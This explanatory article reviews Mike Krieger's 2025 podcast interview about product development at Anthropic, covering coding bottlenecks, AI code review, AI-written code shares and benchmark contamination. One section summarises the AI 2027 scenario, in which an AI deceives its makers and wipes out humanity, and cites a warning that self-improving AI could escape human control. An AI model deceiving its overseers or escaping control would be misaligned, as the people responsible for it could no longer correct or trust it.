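# Mike Krieger on Lenny's Podcast: product work at an AI lab

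## The conversation and the moment it was recorded

Mike Krieger is a software engineer who co-founded the photo-sharing app Instagram and later became chief product officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He held that job in the spring of 2025, when he talked for 66 minutes with Lenny Rachitsky, who writes a newsletter and hosts a podcast about building software products. Rachitsky released the conversation on 5 June 2025 in Lenny's Newsletter as *Anthropic's CPO on what comes next*. They talked mainly about how product work changes when AI writes much of the code and a better model arrives every few months, but also discussed child-rearing and the rivalry with OpenAI. Krieger said that when AI writes the code, delays move to other parts of the process. He also said that product managers should work alongside the researchers who train the models, and that some kinds of product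 work keep their value.

Remarks in the transcript, *Mike Krieger* on Lenny's Podcast, place the recording about two weeks before the episode's release. Krieger mentioned a model launch and a developer event "this week", and Rachitsky had already tried the new model. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on Thursday, 22 May 2025 (*Introducing Claude 4*, 2025), and the programmer Simon Willison's *Live blog* (2025) recorded Krieger on stage that morning. The two men therefore probably spoke that day or very soon after. Krieger's enthusiasm for the model calls for a little caution, since he was speaking in launch week and had used it inside the company for perhaps a month.

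### From Instagram to Anthropic

Krieger was Instagram's chief technology officer while it grew to a billion users and its engineering team to more than 450 people, according to the hiring announcement that NBC Washington reported. He and his Instagram co-founder, Kevin Systrom, then built Artifact, a news app that used machine learning to find stories suited to each reader. The app did not take off. Krieger told Rachitsky that its users loved it but seldom told others about it, that publishers' mobile pages showed readers pop-ups and video ads, and that a fully remote team found it hard to change course. He reckoned they were putting in ten units of effort for each unit of result. In 2024 the founders decided to stop, and they sold the app to Yahoo.

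AI also influenced that decision, because Krieger had begun to feel that a news app was a small use of his time while AI was changing everything else. Joel Lewenstein, an old friend from Stanford, told him that Anthropic needed a chief product officer. Claude 3 had just come out, and Krieger concluded that the company had a good research team and a very early product.

He joined Anthropic in May 2024, when product and engineering together had only about 30 people, according to *Anthropic's hunt to find the next Claude Code* in Alex Heath's newsletter, Sources. By the autumn of 2025 the product organisation had grown to several hundred, and Krieger told Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, that he wanted to leave and start a company. He stayed to work on experimental products instead. In January 2026 Anthropic announced in *Introducing Labs* that Krieger would join Anthropic Labs, which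 builds these products, and that Ami Vora would lead the main product organisation. The episode was recorded about a year into his executive job, some seven months before he gave it up.

### How a change reaches the user

Krieger and Rachitsky assumed their listeners knew how a software company turns an idea into a change that users see. One of Krieger's examples, a button, makes the process easy to follow.

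Claude's chat app has a feature called Artifacts (unrelated to the news app), which displays documents and code Claude has produced. Users could copy an artifact with a button. Anthropic wanted to let them download it too, so it turned the copy button into an export button and moved copying into a drop-down menu.

In a change of this kind, a product manager decides with the team what to build and for whom, and coordinates the work until it ships. A designer decides what the button looks like and where the menu opens. An engineer then writes the code or has Claude Code write it. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that reads, writes and runs code on a user's instructions. The engineer submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change to the company's shared code, and someone reviews it. Once accepted, the change enters the merge queue, where accepted changes wait for the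 system to combine and test them before they go live for users.

Users did not much like the change. Some asked, "How do I copy now?", and Krieger conceded that the team had "probably got it not quite right". He wanted Claude to notice the complaints and, an hour later, offer a pull request that put the old button back. Eventually, he thought, it might also set up an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. He thought the models were held back less by their ability to reason and propose than by their access to the right information, such as the channel where the complaints arrived. Anthropic designed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this problem, as an open standard that lets AI models reach outside data and tools through one kind of connection.

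A button is part of the software around the model. If a team wants Claude itself to behave differently, say to produce better artifacts, it needs post-training, which teaches a model particular skills and behaviour after its first broad training. Researchers do this work, which is why Krieger cared so much about where product managers sit.

### A forecast about coding

Rachitsky began by asking what Krieger had changed his mind about since joining. Krieger said Claude had become a useful partner in thinking about strategy. He also said he now took short timelines, meaning estimates that AI will soon reach very high levels of ability, "a lot more seriously".

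As evidence, Krieger cited a forecast Amodei had made in 2024. Krieger recalled that the best models were then solving about 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and that Amodei predicted they would reach 90% "by the end of 2025 or something like that". Krieger correctly put the new models at about 72%; InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 4 Family and Claude Code* (2025) gives 72.5% for Claude Opus 4. Amodei had complained to him the day before that people kept laughing at his predictions until they came true, though Amodei acknowledged that some would be wrong.

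SWE-bench is an evaluation, a repeatable test of how well a model or product does a given task. It uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source projects written in Python. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the human fix, and has to write its own change without access to the tests that decide whether it passes. Some of these tests check that the problem is fixed, and others check that nothing else has broken. In 2024 OpenAI had each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems reviewed by three engineers, and kept 500 that seemed fair. AI companies have mostly quoted their scores on this subset, called SWE-bench Verified.

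Krieger thought that progress had gone "pretty much as predicted". By his figures, the score had risen 22 points since the forecast and needed to rise another 18 in the remaining seven months, which was not absurd to expect. But on 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* put the best score at 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The record at the end of 2025 can hardly have been higher, so the forecast, at least as Krieger recalled it, missed by at least nine points. The model that scored 80.9% was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*.

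The date when a model first passed 90% is harder to establish. On 27 April 2026 Trend Reader (2026), an unsigned blog, put the newest generation "in the 90s". The blog is careless, since it reports a GPT-4 score on SWE-bench Verified for early 2024, some months before OpenAI published that benchmark. If it is nonetheless right about the newer models, they passed 90% between late February and late April, and Amodei was two to four months early.

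By then the number had lost much of its meaning. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, for two reasons. The first was faulty tests. Its engineers audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. In one, the hidden tests require a function name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. A model that repaired every bug correctly but could not guess such unstated requirements might therefore score only about 84%. A higher score is possible, since OpenAI described some of the faulty problems as extremely difficult rather than impossible, but 84% is below the 90% that Amodei had forecast.

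The other reason was that models had seen the answers in training, since the problems and their fixes are public and companies train models on public code. OpenAI probed its own GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and got each to reproduce details of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. Gemini recited a fix when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI also found that models trained on a problem are more likely to pass it, because they have information that the description leaves out.

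A competitor led the benchmark when OpenAI retired it, but OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own model. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the independent research group Epoch AI, also labels the benchmark as flawed. OpenAI told other developers to switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but after a later audit it estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken too.

Krieger's case partly holds up. The rise in SWE-bench scores from 50% to about 81% in not much more than a year is fast, even if memorized answers account for some of it. Someone planning products for the following half-year would have been foolish to ignore it, and a delay of a few months matters little for that purpose. But SWE-bench is thin evidence for the bigger claim that AI as a whole was on Amodei's schedule, because it is a single benchmark with faulty tests and leaked answers. Krieger also said that he did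 not know exactly how the timelines would play out.

### Two browser tabs

He had also been reading *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading AI company uses its models to do AI research, each generation speeds up the development of the next, and by late 2027 the systems far exceed human ability. In the worse of its two endings, the AI deceives its makers and eventually wipes out humanity.

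Krieger recalled having the scenario open in one browser tab and his product strategy in another. "Wait, am I the character in the story?" he asked himself. The year 2027 sounded distant until he remembered that it was already the middle of 2025. Models were gaining memory and could act on their own for longer. The early chapters of the scenario describe roughly these abilities, and his teams were turning them into products. The anecdote isn't evidence that the scenario is correct, but it shows how close speculative fiction had come to seem, to someone in his position, to the plan for the second half of the year.

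Rachitsky said the paper had scared him and asked how to avoid the bad ending. Krieger answered by explaining why he had taken the job. In early 2024 he had watched the models improve, looked at his children, and concluded that they would grow up with AI whatever he did. He wanted to spend his time where he could best "nudge things towards going well". He said people would have to agree on what going well looks like and what relationship between humans and AI they want. They would also have to work out what to build and research along the way, and how to tell whether they were getting what they wanted. Some of these were product questions, he said, and others were for research, including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

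These are sensible questions, and nobody should expect a safety programme from an unscripted minute on a podcast about product management. But Krieger did not say what Anthropic would do if the answers were bad, and Rachitsky moved on to what skills children should learn without pressing him. Krieger's account of his motives is consistent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Adds Instagram Co-Founder Mike Krieger as Chief Product Officer* quotes his statement on his appointment in May 2024, in which he spoke of AI's immense potential and of Anthropic's "talent, principles and technology". Later in the podcast episode, he called Anthropic the AI company he would have hoped to found himself.

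His answer assumes that a company can steer the technology by leading its development. In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were to start trading, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety attacked that assumption in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It said that Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) explained that the term "recursively self-improving AI" refers to AI systems that do the work of building better AI systems. That closely describes the plot that Krieger had open in his other tab.

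## What slows a team down once AI writes most of the code

In 2025, Anthropic's engineers were using Claude Code to write so much more code, and submitting so many more pull requests, that they overloaded the merge queue and the company had to redesign it. On Lenny's Podcast, Krieger compared the experience to *The Goal*, a classic book about process optimisation. A factory produces goods only as fast as its slowest machine, and if the manager speeds up a different machine, half-finished parts pile up in front of the slow one. In software, the slowest step had usually been writing the code. Once Claude Code sped that up, Krieger kept finding new bottlenecks in the steps before and after it.

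Before coding starts, deciding what to build and getting everyone to agree slow a team down. Krieger wanted to give his teams a "minimum viable strategy", just enough direction for them to go off and build, but admitted he hadn't got it right yet. Once building starts, teams have to keep out of each other's way and think through unusual cases early, so that engineers don't get stuck on them later. The finished code then has to go through review and the merge queue, which Krieger compared to air traffic control. Someone also has to combine the separate changes into a coherent product, launch it and explain it to users.

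Krieger didn't think coding had become trivial. It still took an engineer to know what to ask the AI, or how to split a change between the part users see and the part that runs on the company's servers.

### A feature that takes 20 days

In an invented example, a feature takes a team 20 working days. AI then makes the coding ten times faster and changes nothing else.

| Stage | Before | With coding ten times faster |
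|---|---|---|
| Deciding and agreeing | 4 days | 4 days |
| Coding | 11 days | 1.1 days |
| Review | 2 days | 2 days |
| Merging, testing and launch | 3 days | 3 days |
| Total | 20 days | 10.1 days |

The feature ships about twice as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other nine days would remain, so the team could go at most 2.2 times as fast as before. This is Amdahl's law, from computing. If coding takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Here p is 0.55 and s is 10, which gives 1.98. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how AI is speeding up the company's work, applied the same law to organisations and reported that human code review had become a new bottleneck.

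The table optimistically assumes that review still takes two days. Engineers who finish coding in a day start on the next feature, so the reviewers have more to read. Suppose the reviewers can handle five pull requests a day and used to receive four. If eight now arrive, the backlog grows by three a day and reaches 60 after 20 working days, which is 12 days of reviewing. The team would ship five pull requests a day instead of four, but a feature that joined the queue at that point would take about 22 days, longer than before anyone used AI.

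### A second Claude reads the code

One remedy is to have AI review the code as well. Krieger said the Claude Code team, which he thought worked in the most futuristic way of any team at Anthropic, had gone furthest with this. Early on, its engineers read each other's pull requests line by line. They then found that Claude was generally right, and that its pull requests were often too large for most people to review. By May 2025 they had a different Claude review the code while people did something closer to acceptance testing, running the result and checking that it did what it should.

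Krieger said this had gone well so far, but he could imagine it "going off the rails" and leaving a code base nobody could maintain and even Claude Code could not understand. The worry is reasonable, because acceptance testing checks whether the program works now and can't catch code so tangled that the next change breaks it. A second Claude may also miss the kinds of mistake the first one makes.

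One of Krieger's success stories adds to the concern. Someone at Anthropic who was annoyed by a detail of Claude Code went from complaint to pull request in an hour by talking to Claude, without knowing the programming language the tool was written in. This is a good way to get a detail fixed, but it means the person who submitted the code could not have judged its quality.

### How much of the code AI wrote

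Rachitsky told listeners that AI now wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, and Lenny's Newsletter repeated the figure in the episode's takeaways. He had heard it from an engineering lead there, and in his question to Krieger he also mentioned figures as low as 70%. Krieger gave his own numbers. In October 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed the 90% figure in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. Krieger returned to the subject at the Cisco AI Summit on 3 February 2026. Cisco's *Enterprise & AI* page lists the session, and ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself* quotes it. Anthropic published its own measurement in June.

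| Date | Who | Claude's or AI's share | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Rachitsky | 90% | Anthropic's "code", undefined |
| May 2025 | Krieger | Over half, "probably over 70%" | Pull requests |
| May 2025 | Krieger | 95% or more, as a guess | The code of Claude Code itself |
| October 2025 | Greenblatt | About 50% | Lines merged across the company |
| February 2026 | Krieger | "Effectively 100%" | Code for most products |
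| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Lines merged to production |

Pull requests vary in size, so Claude's share of pull requests can differ from its share of lines. If Claude submits seven fixes of 50 lines each and an engineer submits three features of 500 lines each, Claude has written 70% of the pull requests but 19% of the lines. Krieger described Claude's pull requests at Anthropic as unusually large, so its share of lines there should have been higher than its share of pull requests. Yet Greenblatt's estimate for lines is lower than Krieger's for pull requests, even though it came five months later. Krieger may have been thinking mainly of the product teams, or counting pull requests to which people had also contributed. Greenblatt, an outsider working from public statements and private conversations with employees, may have guessed too low.

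AI's share also depends on what counts as code. Programmers write many small scripts that they run once and throw away. Greenblatt thought AI's share would be closer to 90% than to 50% if all useful code were counted, including these scripts. Anthropic later said that its leaders' public claims of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only code that engineers merged to production. The 80% is probably a little low, because the company's system for attributing lines to Claude has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

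Krieger gave no measurement to support his figure of "effectively 100%". Nolan (2026) had reported similar statements a few days earlier in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. The figure may well have been true of the products Krieger had in mind, but "most products" leaves out much of the code an AI company writes.

All this became contentious because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. That autumn he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to many teams. Greenblatt judged the forecast probably false and expected it to take nine to 15 months to come true. Fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic could confirm that AI had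 written somewhat more than 80% of merged lines. By the usual meaning of his words, Amodei was well off on timing, but he was much closer on the direction, since the share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code's first release in February 2025.

### How much faster the work went

AI's share of the code is a poor guide to a team's speed. Greenblatt guessed that engineers on a team with 90% AI-written code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that is of little use but still raises AI's share. Anthropic's staff also had a reason to use Claude even where it didn't help much, since they were testing their own product and learning how to use it.

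The company's own figure is far higher. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines ignores their quality. It also polled 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

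Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were worth having, but Anthropic would not otherwise have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so it would be wrong to count those years as saved.

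METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, looked instead at the end result, which for an AI company is better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal data, though the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. It gave little weight to informal staff polls, where some estimates reached 12 times.

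The estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but said it had no decisive evidence and that Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argued for a share below 50%. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy more of it, so some of the speed-up comes from the extra computing power. He used a model of Greenblatt's in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling both inputs doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%.

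By the same formula, the employees' fourfold estimate and METR's twofold one could both be about right. With computing power held fixed, four times the labour gives about 2.1 times the progress. Eight times the labour would give about 3.1 times, slightly above the top of METR's range, so the eightfold rise in code is easier to believe as a count of lines than as a gain in useful work. This arithmetic is rough, since lines of code are not the same as labour and Anthropic's computing power changed over the period.

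METR's work bears only indirectly on Krieger's argument, because it measured how models improve, not how products ship. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That doesn't refute Krieger, since a process held to half its possible speed by a bottleneck can still get faster. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the point. He also reported that Greenblatt, the best-known sceptic of Anthropic's numbers, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which was too low if METR is right.

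### From complaint to pull request

Krieger had wanted Claude to read users' complaints about the export button and offer a fix an hour later. He thought this was "very achievable this year" (2025). By July 2026 Anthropic had a product that did it. Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team described the product on stage to Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*.

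Claude Tag puts Claude into a team's Slack channels. Once someone tells it to watch a channel for bug reports, it writes a pull request for each report and alerts the engineer who last worked on that part of the code. Wu said that an internal version was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. That figure is not a decline from the 70% Krieger gave for Claude Code a year earlier, because engineers still used Claude Code for their most complex tasks.

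The forecast came true, though perhaps late. Anthropic released Claude Tag to customers about half a year after Krieger's deadline, and Wu didn't say when the internal version started handling bug reports. She also didn't say how many of those pull requests began with a complaint rather than a direct request from a colleague.

Krieger's diagnosis, that the models lacked access to information more than ability, was fairly accurate. Claude Tag depends on reading the team's messages, remembering its preferences and looking up how people use the product. But the models had also improved a great deal by then. Wu said the newest model could build many features at the first attempt, so access can't have been the only thing they lacked in 2025.

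Krieger predicted more broadly that the way Anthropic built and shipped software would change a lot within a year, because carrying on as before would be "very painful". Wu's account supports him, and goes beyond the worked example above by suggesting that fast coding had also shortened the planning stage. Two years earlier, she said, a product manager might spend six months agreeing on a detailed plan before anyone wrote code. The time from idea to building had since fallen from between six and 12 months to perhaps a week. A team that can build something in a day has less need to argue about it first. But she was comparing an ordinary company's slow project with her own team's quick one, so her figures don't show a 25-fold speed-up. Skipping the plan can also go wrong, as Krieger found when his Labs team "way overbuilt" the first version of a product (in Every's *AI Makes Building Products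 Easy*).

### What people still review

Code review at Anthropic had changed more than anything else. An automated Claude reviewer now read every pull request for Claude Code and often did most of the reviewing. A named engineer, called a code owner, still had to approve each change to critical parts, such as the core of the program and the standing instructions it gives the model. Claude alone reviewed changes to what Wu called the "outer layers".

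The team took more than six months to get there. At first people reviewed everything. Once the automated reviewer seemed to catch every problem in a set of files, the team stopped reading changes to those files. Whenever something went wrong in production, engineers found the pull requests that caused it and added them to an evaluation, to test whether later versions of the reviewer caught the same mistakes. This was more careful than the arrangement Krieger described in 2025, because the team had a record of what the reviewer missed and could extend its trust a few files at a time.

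But a team can count only the problems somebody has found, and people find fewer once they stop reading the code. Anthropic tested its AI reviewer on past changes to claude.ai and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents before they reached users. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third of them is a real gain when people also review the code. The test didn't measure whether the reviewer would catch everything people used to catch, which it would also have to do if it worked alone.

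Anthropic has not reported the unmaintainable code base that Krieger feared. Its staff do not fully agree about quality, but many thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they were judging their own company's product. If Shihipar is right that rewriting a program from scratch is now practical, a tangled code base would also be a less serious problem. Even so, one employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", which sounds like an early sign of the problem Krieger had in mind.

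### Review outside the AI labs

Other companies have had a harder time with review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied one of them before and after a "2x mandate". After the mandate, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge, and 22% longer overall. Across the company, the queue for reviews in which a person wrote a comment never returned to its earlier speed.

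The study calls its estimate of a delay of a fifth conservative, so the real delay may be longer, though a fifth may seem mild next to the 12-day backlog in the illustration. The study found no sudden drop in quality, but its measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability. Engineers may also have given AI the safer changes, which would make AI's record look better than it is.

This is one company's experience, and research on the subject is inconsistent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that earlier studies disagree on whether AI-written pull requests are larger or smaller than human ones, and on whether reviewers accept them more or less often.

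There is also some evidence against the remedy Anthropic chose. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) studied a large multinational company whose developers complained of more and bigger pull requests, and of colleagues who took too little responsibility for AI-written code. Developers who used AI reviewers reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who did not. The most overloaded developers may have been the first to try them. Another possible explanation is that an AI reviewer saves little time when a person still has to read the same code afterwards. The Claude Code team dropped that second reading only for files where it had months of evidence.

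## Working with researchers and building for the next model

Any company that buys access to Claude can write code faster, so speed alone gives Anthropic no lasting lead. Krieger wanted the lead to come from the model. On Lenny's Podcast, he said other companies could build great products on Anthropic's public models, but that Anthropic should focus on what only it could do, which meant combining product work with research.

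Krieger wanted product managers to work with the researchers who do post-training, rather than wait for a finished model and design an app around it, because Anthropic can train Claude to do a particular task better. A startup that wants Claude to draw clearer charts can write longer instructions, supply examples and check the output, but a competitor can copy all of that, and neither company can get far beyond what Claude learned in training.

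### From a user's problem to a trained skill

Krieger described this way of working only in outline, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. The product team finds something users need that the model does badly.
2. Product managers and researchers agree on what doing it well would look like, and the researchers train the model towards that.
3. The product team builds the feature around the new skill.
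4. What goes wrong in the product goes back to the researchers for the next round of training.

Krieger's main example was the version of Artifacts that came with Claude 4. Someone from a post-training team joined some product people, and together they changed how artifacts looked in the app and what Claude could do with them. He said prompting the existing model "a little bit" would not have been enough.

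The memory feature shows why product teams have to start talking to researchers early. In a product review the day before the recording, Krieger suggested the team talk to the researchers, who had just added new memory abilities to Claude 4. The team had been talking to them for weeks and could already show how the feature would use those abilities. Krieger said the product managers who worked this way got the best feedback from both research and engineering.

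### Where the "10x" came from

Rachitsky raised the subject because of a 2024 panel with Krieger and Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. As Rachitsky remembered it, Krieger had put some product people with the researchers and others on the app, and had found that almost all the leverage came from those working with the researchers. Krieger said this was still true, and that he now felt strongly about it, though he had not at the time of the panel.

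Summaries of the panel are less definite. Recall's *A conversation with Kevin Weil (OpenAI CPO), Mike Krieger (Anthropic CPO)* (2024) lists three ways to plan a product around a model that is still changing. A team can estimate how good the model will be and build for that, choose the abilities it wants and fine-tune for them with researchers, or combine design and research from the start. Product Tapas' *A Conversation with OpenAI's CPO Kevin Weil, Anthropic's CPO Mike Krieger* (2024) credits Krieger with bringing product managers into design and fine-tuning early. Neither summary compares the results of the two arrangements.

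According to Rachitsky's episode notes in Lenny's Newsletter, placing product managers with researchers "yields 10x the impact of traditional product development", and Krieger had moved "almost all product resources" to research teams. Krieger said neither in the episode, only that the balance had shifted further towards research. He later said of founder-type engineers with good design and product support, "I'm 10 times more a believer in that than before." This may be where the "10x" in the notes came from, but it describes how much his opinion had changed on a different subject, so the episode gives no grounds for quoting the figure as a measurement or attributing it to Krieger.

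### How good the case is

Without the number, the case rests on Krieger's judgement. He was well placed to judge, since he had watched both arrangements from the inside for a year. But he didn't compare features built with and without researchers, and he was defending his own policy.

By the account Krieger gave Rachitsky, however, neither Claude Code nor MCP began with a product manager sitting beside a researcher. One engineer, Boris Cherny, started Claude Code as an internal project. Two engineers created MCP because they wanted to stop rebuilding every connection from scratch. Still, Claude Code has surely gained a great deal from Anthropic's work on training models to code.

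The argument also has a weakness. If Anthropic trains a skill into a model it sells to everyone, its customers get the skill too. Anthropic earns money from that, but its own app may get little more than a head start and a better fit between the feature and the model.

OpenAI's practice gives Krieger's view some support. According to *Kevin Weil on OpenAI and the Future of AI Products*, a summary of Weil's own appearance on the podcast, OpenAI developed the evaluations, the fine-tuning and the product in parallel for Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks. Both companies could be mistaken, but Krieger's view was not unique to Anthropic. Anthropic's product and research staff were still working together a year later, when Wu told Willison that the Claude Code team often met the people who train the models to discuss what the next generation should be able to do.

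Rachitsky pointed out that most companies don't work this way. Most have no model to train, so their product managers have no such researchers to sit with. After Wu's 2026 appearance on the same podcast, Bagel AI's *Fast Doesn't Mean Right* argued that Anthropic's way of working only works at Anthropic. Bagel AI sells software to product teams, so it has a commercial interest in saying this. It was criticizing the speed of Anthropic's releases, but its argument applies more strongly to embedding product managers with researchers. A bank or a small software firm can copy little more than the habit of talking early to whoever controls the technology.

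### Building what the model almost manages

Krieger's advice for companies that build on somebody else's model was to be willing to "break the model and then be surprised by the next model", as the companies that got the most out of Claude had been. Rachitsky had interviewed the makers of three AI coding tools, Cursor, Lovable and Bolt, and all had told him that Claude 3.5 Sonnet finally made their products work. According to Krieger, such companies had tried earlier models and run into their limits, so they had a product ready when a better model arrived.

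A modest improvement in the model can suddenly make such a product usable. For example, if an agent has to get ten steps right in a row and gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task only about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). At 98% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time.

These examples understate the risk of the advice because Rachitsky's guests were people whose bet had paid off. A company would not have been on the podcast if the ability it built for arrived two years too late, or if it ran out of money while waiting. Companies can limit the risk by selling something that is useful before it is reliable. According to Product Tapas, Weil gave the example of GitHub Copilot at the 2024 panel. The coding assistant's early models were far from perfect, but it still saved programmers time because they could correct what it wrote.

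Anthropic's own teams follow the same advice. *How Anthropic's product team moves faster than anyone else*, the Lenny's Newsletter notes to Wu's episode, recommends building products that don't yet fully work, so that the team is ready when the next model makes them work. According to *Cat Wu on AI Product*, a summary of the episode, Anthropic tried to build automated code review, one such product, several times before newer models made it reliable enough to release. Wu also warned against taking this approach too far, saying that it was easy to design for some enormously capable future model and that the hard part was getting the most out of the current one.

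Faster coding has shortened the lead a company gains by starting early. A company that waited for the better model might have needed months of building in 2025, but only a couple of weeks by 2026. One that started early still knows where the old model failed and what users wanted from it, and this knowledge is most useful if turned into tests.

### Swapping in a new model

Krieger advised companies to have a repeatable way to test whether a new model improves their product. In the simplest version, a team records real requests and what the product did with them, decides what counts as success, runs the same requests through the new model and compares the results. He also mentioned A/B tests and internal evaluations, and admitted that some of it was still "vibes".

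Deciding what counts as success takes the most thought. In *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, published in Lenny's Newsletter, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluations, advise teams to look for errors in real user sessions before writing any tests. A talk published by AI Engineer (2025) gives an example of a finished criterion: the product's answers should be acceptably snarky, without being mean, 80% of the time. People can disagree with the 80% figure, but it is specific enough to debate. Krieger said on another podcast that two years earlier many firms had adopted AI out of fear of missing out, without defining success (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

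A company's own tests matter more than public benchmarks in this work. Krieger said Anthropic ultimately had to serve a "Cursor bench", which existed only in Cursor's own testing and its customers' use. In July 2026, he said in AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Builds* that evaluations written by finance startups had become useful for checking whether new models were getting better at financial work.

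Small tests can mislead, though. If the old model passes 80 of 100 tasks and the new one passes 84, the difference could easily be luck, since each score has a standard error of about four points. A team needs to add more tasks or look closely at the ones where the two models' results differ.

The Claude Code team has taken this furthest. Wu told Willison that the team built up its evaluations mainly so that a new model could directly replace the old one. The team runs them all to check, for example, that Claude Fable 5 is strictly better than Claude Opus 4.8. It also turns users' complaints into tests. Users disliked it when Claude Code finished two parts of a five-part job and asked whether to continue, so the team began writing evaluations for such behaviour. Wu said that these did not yet cover everything and that the team was never completely confident in a change to its instructions.

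Shihipar told Willison that the Claude Code team had fewer evaluations in its early days and relied heavily on employees using the product. So a small team can start by paying close attention to its users and add evaluations as the product grows.

Besides passing the tests, a model swap can involve revising the prompt. By July 2026 the team had cut Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's request, by 80% for the newest models. Opus 4-era models had needed many examples, but the newer ones did better without them because they came up with better ideas than the examples suggested. Flat prohibitions could also confuse a model when they clashed with what the user wanted. One instruction had told Claude to always verify interface changes, which made little sense if the user had asked for a quick wording change.

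The older models kept the full prompt, so a team using several models may have to maintain several sets of instructions. Willison noted that OpenAI gives similar advice. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests, shorter system prompts raised coding agents' scores by roughly 10–15% and cut the text they processed by 41–66%. Weil had earlier recommended putting examples in the prompt when a team can't fine-tune a model. That was reasonable advice for the models at the time, but a team that hasn't retested it might now be paying more for worse results.

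### Intelligence, context and the application

Krieger told Rachitsky that the usefulness of an AI product depends on three things: the model's intelligence, its context and memory, and the application and interface around it. He called this a "fake equation" and said a product needs all three. The factors combine more like multiplication than addition, because a new model can pass every test and still give a useless answer if it has no relevant information.

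Krieger gave the example of asking Claude about Anthropic's product strategy. On its own, Claude might search the web and summarise what outsiders had written, but with access to the right internal documents and Slack conversations, it could answer from what Anthropic's staff had decided.

MCP supplies this second part. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that connects to a source such as Slack and lists what an AI application can look up or do there. The model picks an action from the list, and the server carries it out and returns the result. Connecting three AI assistants to 20 outside tools separately would require 60 pieces of software, but a common standard reduces that to 23, one for each assistant and one for each tool.

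Krieger acknowledged a commercial motive for making MCP an open standard. Anthropic was the challenger, and few companies would build connections for Claude alone, but they might if ChatGPT and Gemini could use them too. He cited the programmer Joel Spolsky's advice to "commoditize your complements", which means making the things customers need alongside your product cheap and plentiful. An open standard also gives rivals the same connections, so Anthropic can't keep its lead through MCP. It has to train models that use the connections better, or build a better application around them. This fits Krieger's case for putting product managers with researchers.

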